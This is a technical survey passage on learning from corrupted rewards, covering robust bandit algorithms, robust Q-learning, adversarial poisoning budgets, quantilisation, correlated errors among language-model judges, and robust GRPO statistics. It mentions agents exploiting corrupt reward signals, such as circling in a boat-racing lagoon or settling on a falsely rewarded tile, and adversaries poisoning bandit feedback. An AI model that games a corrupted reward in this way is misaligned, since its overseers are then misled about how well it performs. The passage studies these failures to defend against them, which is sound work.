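In the bonus, b and the term with 2βε never shrink, because they allow for errors that more data cannot remove. Suppose the designer gives HuberUCB the values that fit real jackpots, so that σ is 49.7 and β is 199 for the second machine. Huber's estimate settles at 2 and the permanent part of the bonus at about 29, of which 4 allows for corruption and 25 for bias. Huber's estimator limits the effect of extreme rewards, but this bonus for uncertainty raises the total to about 31, so the learner keeps pulling the second machine. It would do so even if the steady machine paid 30, and would then lose 25 per pull if the jackpots were real and 30 if they were false.

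Basu and colleagues prove that the number of pulls HuberUCB spends on an inferior arm grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, provided that the arm's gap Δ to the best arm is large enough:

$$(\Delta-2b)(p-\varepsilon)>8\beta\varepsilon$$

For the second machine with real jackpots, this requires another machine worth at least 66 more per pull, so the theorem does not cover the steady machine that pays 30. The requirement is weaker when rewards are symmetric, because b is then 0. At 1 per cent contamination and a cutoff of 4σ, a gap of 0.43σ is always enough.

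HuberUCB is also slow, since it recomputes every estimate from the full history. A faster version, SeqHuberUCB, recomputes them only when the number of readings reaches a power of two and uses an approximation in between. Its proven regret bound is three to four times as large as HuberUCB's.

### Gaps that corruption can hide

No algorithm can do well when the gap between the arms' average payouts is too small. Suppose one arm pays 1 with probability 62.5 per cent, another pays 1 with probability 37.5 per cent, and both otherwise pay 0. If 20 per cent of readings are false, the corrupter can make every false reading 0 for the better arm and 1 for the worse one, so both arms show 1 exactly half the time.

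Basu and colleagues analyze pairs of this kind, in which the arms are mirror images with the same standard deviation σ. The corrupter can make them identical whenever

$$\Delta\le\frac{2\sigma\varepsilon}{\sqrt{1-2\varepsilon}}$$

which is about 0.11σ at 5 per cent contamination and 0.52σ at 20 per cent. Above that limit the learner can tell the arms apart, but it has to work with a smaller corrupted gap,

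$$\bar\Delta=\Delta(1-\varepsilon)-2\varepsilon\sigma$$

The factor 1 − ε appears because only that share of readings is uncorrupted, and the last term is roughly how much false readings can shrink the gap between the two averages. At 5 per cent contamination, a true gap of 0.2σ shrinks to Δ̄ = 0.09σ. The number of pulls needed grows like σ²/Δ̄², so the learner needs about five times as many as it would with clean data.

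When the gap exceeds 2σ, the lower bound on the number of pulls depends only on ε, the contamination rate. A reading can be at most (1 − ε)/ε times as likely under one explanation as under the other, because the corrupter could always have produced it. At 1 per cent contamination that ratio is 99, so one reading cannot establish even a very large difference between two arms.

### CRIMED

*CRIMED* (Agrawal, Mathieu and colleagues, 2023) derives a lower bound on regret for any family of reward distributions and gives an algorithm that matches it exactly in the long run when rewards are Gaussian with a known variance. HuberUCB matches its own bound only up to a constant factor, and only in some cases. CRIMED also works for any known ε below one half, compared with one fifth for HuberUCB.

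CRIMED estimates each arm by its median. After some initial pulls of every arm, it finds the highest median and gives each arm a the score

$$N_a\,\mathrm{kl}_a+\log N_a$$

where N_a is the number of pulls so far. The quantity kl_a measures how much one reading can reveal about the arm's inferiority after the corrupter has made it look as similar as possible to the best arm. It is 0 for the arm with the highest median. The learner pulls the arm with the lowest score, so it returns to an arm when there is little evidence against it or when it has rarely tried it.

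For Gaussian rewards the smallest detectable gap is

$$\Delta_{\min}=2\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{1}{2(1-\varepsilon)}\right)$$

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding point of the standard normal distribution. If 20 per cent of an arm's readings are false and very high, the median of all its readings is the 62.5th percentile of the true rewards, which is 0.32σ above their mean. The corrupter can raise one arm's median by this much and lower the other's by the same amount, so it can hide a gap of 0.64σ.

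The table compares this limit with the one for Basu and colleagues' mirror-image arms. The last row uses the earlier two-world construction, in which one machine has rare large gains and the other has rare large losses.

| True rewards | Gap hidden at ε = 1% | at ε = 5% | at ε = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror-image arms paying 0 or 1 | 0.02σ | 0.11σ | 0.52σ |
| Gaussian | 0.03σ | 0.13σ | 0.64σ |
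| Rare large gains or losses | 0.20σ | 0.47σ | 1.15σ |

A gap above the limits in the first two rows therefore does not guarantee that a learner that expects jackpots is safe. If its 500s are real, the second machine is worth 5 more per pull than a machine that pays nothing. That gap is 0.10σ, five times the first limit, yet a 1 per cent error rate still makes the two machines' readings identical.

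CRIMED gets its precision by assuming that rewards are Gaussian, which practically rules out jackpots. With a plausible σ, a reward of 500 would almost never occur, so ignoring such a reading is correct if the assumption holds. Agrawal and colleagues expect their results to extend to symmetric distributions with a single peak, but leave skewed rewards open because a robust estimate may then be far from the mean. Some earlier work avoided this difficulty by defining the best arm as the one with the highest median, under which the second machine would be worthless. *Mean-based Best Arm Identification in Stochastic Bandits under Reward Contamination* (2021) defines the best arm by its mean, but covers only rewards whose tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's.

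Agrawal and colleagues also prove that a valid confidence interval for an arm's true mean requires a known limit on ε. More exploration by the learner does not remove this requirement.

### Simulations of the two algorithms

Basu and colleagues ran HuberUCB 100 times on each of three problems with three arms. False readings made up 0, 3 or 5 per cent of the total, raising the apparent value of the two worse arms and lowering that of the best. When there was any corruption, regret grew in proportion to time for two algorithms designed for heavy tails and for one designed for rewards that an adversary picks within fixed limits. HuberUCB's regret grew logarithmically after the forced exploration.

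In the first problem, the three arms paid 0 or 1 and had means of 0.1, 0.97 and 0.99. Corrupted readings were almost always 1 for the first two arms and 0 for the third. At 5 per cent corruption, the second arm therefore showed 1 in 97.1 per cent of pulls, and the third, the best arm, in only 94.1 per cent. Two uncorrupted arms with those averages would produce the same readings, so the readings alone can't explain why HuberUCB preferred the third arm. HuberUCB also takes each arm's true standard deviation as an input, and if an arm pays only 0 or 1 and usually pays 1, its mean can be calculated from that number. A learner without that information should have chosen the second arm.

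The second problem used Student's t distributions with three degrees of freedom and means of 0.1, 0.95 and 1. False readings were near 100 for the worse arms and near −1,000 for the best. In the usual scaling of these distributions, the means of the two best arms are only 0.03 standard deviations apart, a gap small enough for 3 per cent corruption to hide. The reported success is therefore stronger evidence of avoiding the first arm and ignoring enormous errors than of finding the best arm.

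The third problem is closer to the jackpot question. Its three arms had power-law tails and means of about 0.15, 0.3 and 0.57, and the best arm's standard deviation of 1.25 was more than twice its mean. HuberUCB again did best. But the best arm also had the highest median, about 0.42, so a learner could find it without giving any weight to its rare large rewards.

Agrawal and colleagues simulated three Gaussian arms with means of 0.8, 0.9 and 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, for 10,000 rounds with 1 per cent corruption. False readings of around 10 for the worse arms and −20 for the best moved the observed averages to about 0.89, 0.99 and 0.79, so a version of the algorithm using ordinary means kept choosing the wrong arm. CRIMED had lower regret than HuberUCB, and false readings with heavy tails made no noticeable difference. A variant with one initial pull per arm did at least as well,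 which supports the authors' suspicion that the long forced exploration is needed only for the proof. The gap between the best two arms was 0.2σ, about eight times the smallest detectable gap.

### Robust Q-learning

Many learners move between states, so an action's value also depends on where it leads. Q-learning keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for each state s and action a, which estimates the total reward from taking that action and acting well afterwards. Later rewards count for less, by a discount factor γ per step. After receiving a reward r and arriving in state s′, the standard algorithm moves the entry part of the way towards

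$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

A single false reward of a million enters the table directly and then spreads to the states that lead there.

Maity and Mitra replace the reward r with a robust estimate. The learner stores every reward it has seen for each state–action pair. When it visits a pair, it computes the trimmed mean of that pair's rewards and replaces the result with 0 if its absolute value exceeds a threshold. The threshold is needed because the trimmed mean's guarantee holds only with high probability, and one failure could put an enormous number into the table.

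For an initial period the threshold is 0, so the learner stores rewards without using them. After that it is

$$G_t=c\,\sigma\left(\sqrt{\frac{4\log(8/\delta_1)}{3\lambda t}}+\sqrt\varepsilon\right)+\max(R,\sigma)$$

where R is a limit on the mean reward, λ is the probability of visiting the least-visited pair, δ₁ is a small failure probability and c is a constant. The threshold falls as data accumulate, but never below R. In a problem with 250 equally visited pairs, a run of a million steps and a 5 per cent overall risk of failure, the initial period lasts about 343,000 steps.

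Trimming and thresholding affect different kinds of jackpot. Trimming removes a jackpot that is rare within one state–action pair, like the 500s of the second machine. It keeps a reward that the same action in the same state nearly always produces, because most of that pair's readings are then high. The threshold affects such a reward only if the reward is larger than the designer thought possible, and then the learner treats it as zero. Maity and Mitra also give a version that needs no limits on the rewards. It replaces those limits in the threshold with a power of t, which eventually exceeds any fixed reward.

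The error in the final table has a part that shrinks like 1/√T over T steps and a permanent part of order

$$\frac{\sigma\sqrt\varepsilon}{\lambda(1-\gamma)}$$

Their lower bound is of order σ√ε/(1 − γ), so no method can improve the dependence on ε. The factor 1/(1 − γ) appears because the same misjudgment recurs at every step. For a learner that keeps pulling the second machine with γ = 0.9, an ambiguity of 5 per pull becomes 50 in total value.

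The two bounds differ by the factor 1/λ, which is at least 250 in a problem with 250 pairs. This factor suggested that corruption does most harm in rarely visited states, but in a later paper Maity and Mitra show that a different algorithm removes it from the permanent error. The algorithm divides the run into long batches and updates the table once at the end of each, using robust averages for all pairs. In a run of a billion steps with γ = 0.9, it makes only 415 updates. Rarely visited states still slow down learning, because their averages use fewer readings.

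This result depends on random corruption, which gives every pair the same ε. An adversary that waited for a rarely visited state could do more damage there.

The later algorithm also handles false observations of the next state. These cause a permanent error of order ε/(1 − γ)², where ε is now the share of false states. The error is proportional to ε instead of √ε because the values of future states have a known range. Ignoring constants, false states and false rewards cause equal error when both shares are 1 per cent and γ is 0.9. At γ = 0.99, false states cause ten times as much error as false rewards. The algorithm also lowers an oversized reward estimate to the threshold instead of to 0, so an unexpectedly good action keeps a high value.

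The proofs in both papers assume that a fixed policy collects the data and keeps trying every action in every state. The learner therefore keeps getting readings from actions it has dismissed, so the proofs do not address early dismissal. The guarantees also leave out the reward the learner loses while exploring.

Some of the simulations did let the learner act on its own estimates. One used CliffWalking, a grid where each step gives a reward of −1 and falling off a cliff gives −100. In 10, 20 or 30 per cent of falls, the corrupter replaced the penalty with a false jackpot of up to 100,000. At 10 per cent and with the largest jackpot, the average observed reward for a fall is almost +10,000. The standard learner's observed rewards were therefore very high during training while its behavior got worse. Maity and Mitra tested the learned policies without corruption, where the best possible score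 is about −13, and report that the robust learner came closer to it. In other tests the corrupter replaced the reward for reaching a goal with a huge penalty, and the robust learner again did better.

These results are encouraging, but they don't test the theorems. The trimming formula in the later paper has no valid cutoffs once ε exceeds about 8 per cent, and the corruption in these games was higher. None of the games contained a real jackpot that was rare within one state–action pair, so the simulations show the benefit of trimming but not its main drawback.

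### Corruption with a fixed budget

The budget model of Lykouris and colleagues limits the total amount of corruption C but lets the adversary choose its timing, so the adversary can exploit the feedback between choices and data. A standard learner tries an arm that looks bad only about log T times in T rounds, so an adversary can keep the best arm out of use by corrupting only those readings. Agrawal and colleagues cite several such attacks that make regret grow in proportion to time with only a logarithmic number of false readings.

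Lykouris and colleagues defend against this by running several copies of an elimination algorithm at different speeds. In each round the learner picks a copy at random, using the fastest about half the time, the next a quarter of the time, and so on. If the corruption budget C is 100, a copy that runs once in 128 rounds meets less than one unit of corruption on average, because the adversary does not know in advance when that copy will run. When a slow copy eliminates an arm, all faster copies eliminate it too. The learner does not need to know C, but it has to wait for a copy slow enough to be reliable.

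With K arms, the resulting regret is of order KC times the regret without corruption. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2019) replaces this product with a sum of two terms, one of order KC and one that grows with log²T. With ten arms and a budget of C = 100, corruption then adds roughly a thousand units of regret instead of multiplying the regret by roughly a thousand. Researchers have since extended these results to linear bandits, where an arm's expected reward is a weighted sum of d known features. According to *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (2026), the best achievable regret for linear bandits is of order d√T + dC, up to logarithmic factors.

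Regret must grow linearly with C for any learner that does well on clean data, as the two machines show. Suppose a learner finds real jackpots quickly and pulls the steady machine only 100 times in 10,000 rounds. With a faulty sensor it gets identical readings, so it again pulls the second machine 9,900 times and loses 9,900. On the 0-to-1 scale, that loss is about 20 units of regret, caused by about 100 units of corruption. Over ten times as many rounds, both numbers are about ten times as large.

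A regret bound of order C therefore offers no protection against the faulty sensor. Ignoring constants, the bound is 100 units, or 50,000 in the original rewards, but over 10,000 rounds a learner can lose at most 10,000 if the jackpots are false and 40,000 if they are real. In this case, not needing to know C means that the learner treats the 500s as real rewards.

HuberUCB and CRIMED can keep regret logarithmic even though the total corruption grows forever and single errors can be any size. This requires that ε and σ are known, the gap is large enough, and the corrupter does not control the timing.

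### When only the largest reward matters

In some searches, a single outstanding result is worth more than a good average. Carpentier and Valko (2014), in *Extreme bandits*, study learners that try to make their largest single reward as large as possible, with applications such as detecting network intrusions. If X is the reward and I_t the arm chosen in round t, the extreme regret over n rounds is

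$$\max_i\mathbb E\Bigl[\max_{t\le n}X_{i,t}\Bigr]-\mathbb E\Bigl[\max_{t\le n}X_{I_t,t}\Bigr]$$

The best arm for finding the largest reward may have a low average. Suppose arm A's rewards start at 1 and exceed x with probability 1/x³, while arm B's start at 0.5 and exceed x with probability 0.25/x². Arm A has the higher mean, 1.5 compared with 1, but the largest of 10,000 rewards averages about 29 for A and 89 for B.

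Arm B is ahead only in the top 1/64 of its rewards, or about 1.6 per cent. A learner that discards the top 2 per cent of each arm's readings removes all the evidence in B's favor, and collecting more data will not restore it. A learner seeking the highest mean can use some trimming if it preserves the ranking of the means, but even light trimming can reverse the ranking when the goal is to find the largest reward.

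Carpentier and Valko's algorithm, ExtremeHunter, estimates the thickness and scale of each arm's tail, predicts the largest reward the arm would produce, and adds an allowance for uncertainty. It assumes that the tails are approximately power laws. Baudry, Russac and Kaufmann (2022), in *Efficient Algorithms for Extreme Bandits*, make weaker assumptions. They split each arm's readings into batches, take the maximum of each batch, and compare arms by a quantile of those maxima, such as the median. *Extreme Bandits using Robust Statistics* (Bhatt, Li and Samorodnitsky, 2021) also avoids a detailed model of the tail. "Robust" in its title means robust to the unknown shape of the distribution, and all three papers assume that the readings are genuine.

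The median of batch maxima somewhat resists false readings, because it stays bounded as long as fewer than half of the batches contain one. At 1 per cent contamination, batches can therefore have at most 68 readings. The median of their maxima is then roughly the level that an honest arm exceeds once in 100 pulls, whereas the best of 10,000 pulls depends on what happens about once in 10,000. To compare arms at that level, the learner has to extrapolate from more common rewards, and it will miss any jackpot unrelated to them.

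More generally, the largest of n rewards depends on events with a probability of about 1/n, so false readings are more common than those events once n is well above 1/ε.

This goal nevertheless makes it easier to choose between the two machines. The learner can pull the steady machine once to secure a reward of 1 and spend all the other rounds on the second machine. If the 500s are real, it will almost certainly get one within 1,000 pulls. If they are false, it has lost nothing, since more pulls of the steady machine would not have raised its maximum.

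The difficulty returns if somebody has to use the result. In a search through 10,000 candidate designs with a 1 per cent error rate, about 100 scores are false. If those scores are all higher than any real design's score, the top 100 or so candidates are worthless, and the best real design ranks just below them.

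## What theory says a second source of evidence adds

A thousand more pulls of the second machine show about ten more 500s whether or not the jackpots are real, so more pulls can't settle the question. If the sensor misfires the same way each time, these readings agree only because they share a fault. Counting the coins in the payout tray gives a reading that does not pass through the sensor. The count is 500 if the jackpot was real and 0 if it was false, so one count is enough to tell.

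The second reading must depend on the truth and must not be affected by the fault in the first. It doesn't have to be more accurate than the first.

### Seeing a reward from another state

Everitt and colleagues proved that an agent can lose almost everything when it can see a state's reward only from inside that state. They also study an alternative called decoupled feedback. In each state, the agent gets a reading of a randomly drawn state's value, though the reading may be blank. Corruption depends on where the agent takes the reading, not on which state the reading describes. For example, a robot whose sensor short-circuits in the shower can still ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is worth anything.

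Their example has two states with rewards of 0 or 1, and the agent knows that at most one state is corrupt. A pair such as (0, 1) gives the rewards of states 1 and 2, in that order.

| Feedback | Seen from state 1 | Seen from state 2 | True rewards still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each state shows only its own reward | (0, ?) | (?, 1) | (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) |
| Decoupled | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

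With ordinary feedback, the agent can rule out only (1, 0), which would require both readings to be false. With decoupled feedback, any answer other than (0, 1) would mean both states are corrupt, so the agent can be certain that the true rewards are (0, 1).

Suppose at most q states are corrupt. The agent can learn the true reward of every state if each one is visible either from a state known to be trustworthy or from more than 2q states. With q = 2, at least three of five readings of the same state are correct, and these agree and outvote the rest. Four readings could split two against two, and the agent could not tell which pair was right. The same limit of one half applies to the median's breakdown point.

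The two-state example has only two viewpoints and q = 1, so it falls just short of the condition. It still works because the two readings happen to agree, and any q + 1 matching readings must include a correct one. If they had disagreed, the agent could not have told which one was correct.

With decoupled feedback, the contamination fraction ε becomes the fraction of corrupt states among those that observe a given state. For the shower's own readings ε is 1, but if the shower can be observed from 20 states and two of them are corrupt, ε is 0.1. The agent also accepts a jackpot of any size at its full value if most of the observing states report it. Mancuso and colleagues, whose method compares each state's reward with those of its neighbors, suggest that the same comparison could help an agent decide which state to ask a supervisor about, which would provide a real second reading.

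The theorem shows only that learning takes a finite time on average. The bound in the proof is very large because the agent explores at random. With 100 states, four actions and an average of up to ten steps between states, it is about 4 × 10¹⁹ steps.

The assumption about corruption is more restrictive. It fits a broken sensor, but not a person who misjudges the same situation wherever the agent asks about it. Everitt and colleagues think careful human evaluations and stories about human values are promising sources, because both can describe distant states. Watching an expert act is less reliable, since the expert's choices mostly concern states near the agent. In one of their examples, the agent can learn from watching the expert only while in the corrupt state, and it stays there forever.

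### Choosing at random among the best

Jessica Taylor proposed quantilisation in 2016, and Everitt and colleagues analyze it for agents without a second source of evidence. A quantilising agent picks at random among the highest-rated options instead of taking the top one. In the simplest version, the agent visits every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there.

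Suppose there are 200 states with rewards between 0 and 1, at most two are corrupt, and δ is 0.9. The theorem assumes that for every δ, at most a share δ of the states is worth less than δ. At least 20 states are therefore worth 0.9 or more. Even if both corrupt states look excellent and are worth nothing, the agent picks a good state with a probability of at least 0.9, so it earns at least 0.81 per step on average. With q corrupt states out of n, the best threshold is 1 − √(q/n), and the regret per step is at most

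$$1-\left(1-\sqrt{q/n}\right)^2$$

This is 0.06 if 0.1 per cent of states are corrupt, 0.19 at 1 per cent and 0.53 at 10 per cent. Under the same assumptions, an agent that maximises observed reward can lose nearly 1 per step.

The agent has to randomise over states, not actions. If 99 of 100 actions lead to the same corrupt state, an agent that picks a random action will almost always end up there.

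Everitt and colleagues simulated a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1, but its true reward was 0. One to four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9, and empty tiles had 0.1. The table gives the average true reward over 100 runs of a million steps. The last column shows what an agent would earn if it chose evenly among the goals and the corrupt tile.

| Goal tiles | Q-learning | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.8 | Even choice |
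|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.72 |

Q-learning settled on the corrupt tile. The quantilising agent did much better with two or four goals, though runs varied widely because one unlucky choice could spoil a run. Most tiles in the grid are worth little, so it doesn't satisfy the theorem's assumption, and these results are evidence that the method can work somewhat beyond the cases the proof covers.

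With a single goal, the results fell well short of an even choice, and Everitt and colleagues don't explain why. Raising the threshold δ from 0.2 to 0.8 increased the observed reward from 0.84 to 0.98, while the true reward fell from 0.38 to 0.05. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the general danger that raising such a threshold seems to improve performance until the agent fails, possibly suddenly.

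Quantilisation gives up rare jackpots by design. Suppose 99 machines pay 1 per pull and another shows jackpots that average 5 per pull. An agent that picks at random among the ten highest-rated machines will choose the jackpot machine one time in ten. If the jackpots are real, it earns 1.4 per pull on average and forgoes 3.6. If they are false and the machine pays nothing, it earns 0.9 and loses only 0.1. A threshold based on reward, such as an average of at least 4, would leave the jackpot machine as the only candidate, so randomising would give no protection.

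The method is better suited to problems with many good solutions. In the boat-racing game, circling in the lagoon scored only about 20 per cent more than winning. An agent that gave up that much observed reward could choose among many ways of winning the race.

### Panels of judges

Developers often use language models as judges to score other models' answers, and a panel of several judges is an obvious second source. The usual method averages their scores. Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026), in *ROPOLL*, apply Huber contamination to each judge, with a contamination fraction αᵢ for judge i and uncorrupted scores that are right on average. If the true score is y and the judge's false scores average μᵢ, the panel's average is off by

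$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\alpha_i(\mu_i-y)$$

Suppose each judge fails on 10 per cent of answers, giving a 0 when the true score is 4. The average is then 0.4 too low, whether the panel has three judges or 300. This bias has no limit if false scores can be any size, but clipping scores to a fixed scale limits it to at most the failure rate times the width of the scale.

They propose replacing the average with the geometric median. If each judge gives a list of scores, such as one for correctness and one for clarity, the geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to the judges' lists:

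$$\hat y=\arg\min_z\sum_{i=1}^N\lVert z-y_i\rVert$$

For a single score, the geometric median is the ordinary median. It has the same breakdown point when each judge gives several scores, so a panel of three judges tolerates one failure. If two of the judges' scores are within a distance r of the truth, the geometric median is within 1.16r of it, whatever the third judge's scores are.

Acharya and colleagues formed panels of three from 13 judges, tested them on three sets of answers with reference scores, and replaced up to half of the individual scores with false ones. On one dataset, with 30 per cent of the score lists replaced by random combinations of the highest and lowest marks, a panel of small models had a typical error of 1.18 with the geometric median and about 1.45 with the average. Under the same corruption, a single judge with 18 times as many parameters as the whole panel had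 an error of 1.55. When the false scores were all zeros or mirror images of the true ones, the errors of the two methods differed by at most 0.3. Without added corruption, the geometric median's error was at most 6.4 per cent larger than the average's.

In the most dramatic result, both the average and the geometric median were useless. Scores ran only from 0 to 4, but with 40 per cent of them replaced by extreme values from a Cauchy distribution, the average had an error of about 4,951 and the geometric median about 9.2. Clipping would have reduced both errors. At that rate of corruption, two or more of the three judges fail on 35 per cent of answers, and no median can tolerate the failure of most of its inputs.

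A panel can also reject a real jackpot. If an answer is excellent in an unusual way and only one judge in three recognizes this, taking the median discards that judge's high score just as it would discard a corrupted one.

### Judges that share an error

The experiments corrupted each judge's scores independently, which is the most favorable case for a panel. If the same trick corrupts every judge's scores, the geometric median is as wrong as the average.

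Suppose the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ. A panel of N judges then carries about as much information as

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent judges, a number that never exceeds 1/ρ. Acharya and colleagues measured how often judges were close to the reference score on the same answers and found correlations of around 0.5. Three such judges are worth about 1.5 independent ones, and a thousand are worth about two.

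In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using 1,000 questions. The average correlation between models was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, but if their errors had been independent, this would have been expected on fewer than one. Unanimous answers were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time. Some of the questions are ambiguous, and Kohli took the majority answer of 100 people as correct. But even on questions where people largely agreed, the panel was worth only about 2.7 independent judges.

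Larger panels and cleverer voting don't solve the problem. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 judges still amounted to about two by this measure. In Kohli's tests, the best weighting scheme that gave stable results closed at most 11 per cent of the gap to independent voting. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) states that no method of selecting among models' answers can succeed on questions that all the models get wrong.

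For a jackpot, the most important error is one where two judges both accept something false. If they do so with probabilities p₁ and p₂ and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept it with probability

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

as Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, point out. Two judges with error rates of 10 and 5 per cent will both be fooled 0.5 per cent of the time if their errors are independent, but up to 5 per cent of the time if the better judge errs only where the other does.

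Choosing judges from different developers may do little to stop them from accepting the same false claims. Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read a model's verdict from its internal activations. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared acceptance of false claims fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent, and with another type of classifier it rose slightly. Choosing the most accurate judges can also make errors more similar. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that accurate models agree more often when both are wrong. Li and colleagues made small panels slightly more accurate by replacing one or two of their strongest members with weaker but less similar models.

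Some shared errors can be detected without knowing the right answer. If two judges both accept "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", both must be wrong about one of them. Gorbett and colleagues use such pairs to calculate a minimum rate of shared error. The method misses any error that the judges make consistently, by accepting the false claim and rejecting the true one, so it would probably miss a trick that always fools both judges.

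### What a check is worth

In the two-machine example, suppose the chance that the jackpots are real is 0.2, the threshold at which both machines are worth 1 per pull on average. A perfect check before the first pull lets the learner choose the second machine if the jackpots are real and earn 5, or the steady machine if they are false and earn 1. The average is then

$$0.2\times5+0.8\times1=1.8$$

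so the check is worth 0.8 per pull, or 0.8N over N pulls. For 1,000 pulls, the learner should be willing to give up as much as 800 for it.

A perfect check is worth most when the chance p of real jackpots is 0.2, because without it the learner is indifferent between the machines. Below 0.2, the learner would normally choose the steady machine, and the check is worth 4p per pull. Above 0.2, it would choose the second machine, and the check is worth 1 − p per pull. The check is therefore worth 0.04 per pull when p is 0.01 and 0.1 when p is 0.9.

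Now suppose the check errs. Let a be its false-positive rate, the share of false jackpots that it passes, and b the share of real jackpots that it rejects. A learner that follows the check gains, compared with always pulling the steady machine,

$$4p(1-b)-(1-p)a$$

per pull. At p = 0.2 this equals 0.8(1 − a − b). With both error rates at 10 per cent, the check is worth 0.64 per pull. With both at 50 per cent, it is a coin toss and worth nothing.

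False positives do much more damage when real jackpots are rare. At p = 0.01, a check with 10 per cent errors of each kind passes about 11 false jackpots for every real one. Jackpots that pass still have only an 8 per cent chance of being real, so the learner should still choose the steady machine, and the check has no value. To be useful, it would need a false-positive rate below about 3.6 per cent.

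A second check can solve this if its errors are independent of the first check's. Both checks then pass a false jackpot only 1 per cent of the time, and two passes raise the chance of a real jackpot from 1 to 45 per cent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, both checks pass a false jackpot 3.7 per cent of the time. Two passes then raise the chance of a real jackpot to only about 19 per cent, which is just below the one-in-five threshold, so the two checks together have no value. The correlation between Kohli's judges was higher than 0.3.

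### Discarding, accepting or holding the reward

A learner can ignore an extreme reward, act on it at once, or hold it until a check comes back. In language-model training, holding would mean leaving the reward out of updates until then. The table shows total true rewards over 1,000 pulls, assuming the learner uses the steady machine while it waits.

| Treatment of the 500s | Jackpots real | Jackpots false | Average at a 0.2 chance |
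|---|---|---|---|
| Discard | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Accept | 5,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Perfect check before the first pull | 5,000 | 1,000 | 1,800 |
| Perfect check after 100 pulls | 4,600 | 1,000 | 1,720 |
| Check with 10% errors before the first pull | 4,600 | 900 | 1,640 |

Waiting 100 pulls for a perfect answer loses 80 in reward on average, half as much as using an immediate check that is wrong 10 per cent of the time. Delay therefore matters fairly little when the learner will use the result many times. The comparison changes if only a few pulls remain or if the check itself uses up a lot of reward. For example, a perfect, immediate check that uses up 100 in reward is worthwhile over 1,000 pulls if the chance of real jackpots is between 2.5 and 90 per cent. Discarding is better below that range, and accepting is better above it.

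### Which readings to check

In *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification*, Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2021) study a learner that can check the true reward of a pull. One of their algorithms checks every pull until it is confident which arm is best, then keeps pulling that arm and ignores all later readings. Over T rounds, its number of checks and its regret both grow only like log T, even if an adversary corrupts every unchecked reading. They prove that no algorithm can achieve regret of this order if its number of checks grows appreciably more slowly. If the learner has a fixed budget of B checks and there are K arms, unlimited corruption can force a regret of order T√(K/B), so halving the regret takes four times as many checks.

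In this model, the learner must choose which pulls to check before it sees their readings. *Communication-Corruption Coupling and Verification in Cooperative Multi-Objective Bandits* (2026) uses the same rule for several learners that share a budget of checks. The rule requires many checks when jackpots are rare, because the learner needs 459 pulls for a 99 per cent chance of seeing one and would have to check them all. If it can see the readings first, it needs to check only one reading of 500, provided that the 500s are either all real or all false.

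However, a learner that checks only high readings can miss real jackpots. If a fault turns real jackpots into zeros, the display never shows a 500, and the learner can find them only by checking pulls that appear to have paid nothing.

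## Experiments with robust reward statistics in language-model training

During training, a language model writes only a few answers to each prompt, often 8 or 16, whereas a bandit algorithm may pull the same arm hundreds of times. The training algorithm then compares each answer's reward with the others in the group. Because these groups are small, researchers have tried replacing their mean and standard deviation with robust statistics.

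### Group-relative training

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) gives answer i in a group of G the weight

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s}$$

where r̄ is the group's mean reward and s its standard deviation. The algorithm makes answers with a positive weight more likely and answers with a negative weight less likely, in proportion to the size of the weight. The group mean replaces the separate network that older methods trained to predict rewards.

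Suppose a verifier marks n₊ answers right and n₋ wrong. The formula then becomes

$$A_+=\sqrt{n_-/n_+},\qquad A_-=-\sqrt{n_+/n_-}$$

If only one of 16 answers succeeds, it gets a weight of √15, or about 3.87, and each failure gets about −0.26. If half succeed, each success gets 1 and each failure gets −1. If all 16 answers get the same mark, every weight is 0 and the model learns nothing from the group. GRPO clips the change in an answer's probability, but *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (Wang, Basu and colleagues, 2026) points out that clipping does not limit the weight.

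Part of the extra weight comes from dividing by the standard deviation. According to *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025), this division makes training more stable by giving larger weights to prompts with consistent rewards and smaller ones to prompts with mixed rewards. Without the division, as in a variant called Dr.GRPO, a lone success has a weight of 0.94 and a success in an even split has a weight of 0.5, so the ratio between them falls from 3.9 to 1.9.

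The extra weight helps if the lone success is a correct solution. If the model solves a hard problem once in 100 attempts, about 14 per cent of its groups of 16 contain exactly one success, and training strongly reinforces it. The rewards look the same if the model never solves the problem but the verifier wrongly passes one answer in 100. In that case, everything the model learns from the problem comes from the verifier's errors.

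### One extreme score in a group of eight

Reward models give continuous scores, which can be extreme. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation*, show that as one reward in a group of G answers grows without limit, its weight approaches √(G − 1). Every other weight approaches −1/√(G − 1), so the differences among the other answers' weights vanish.

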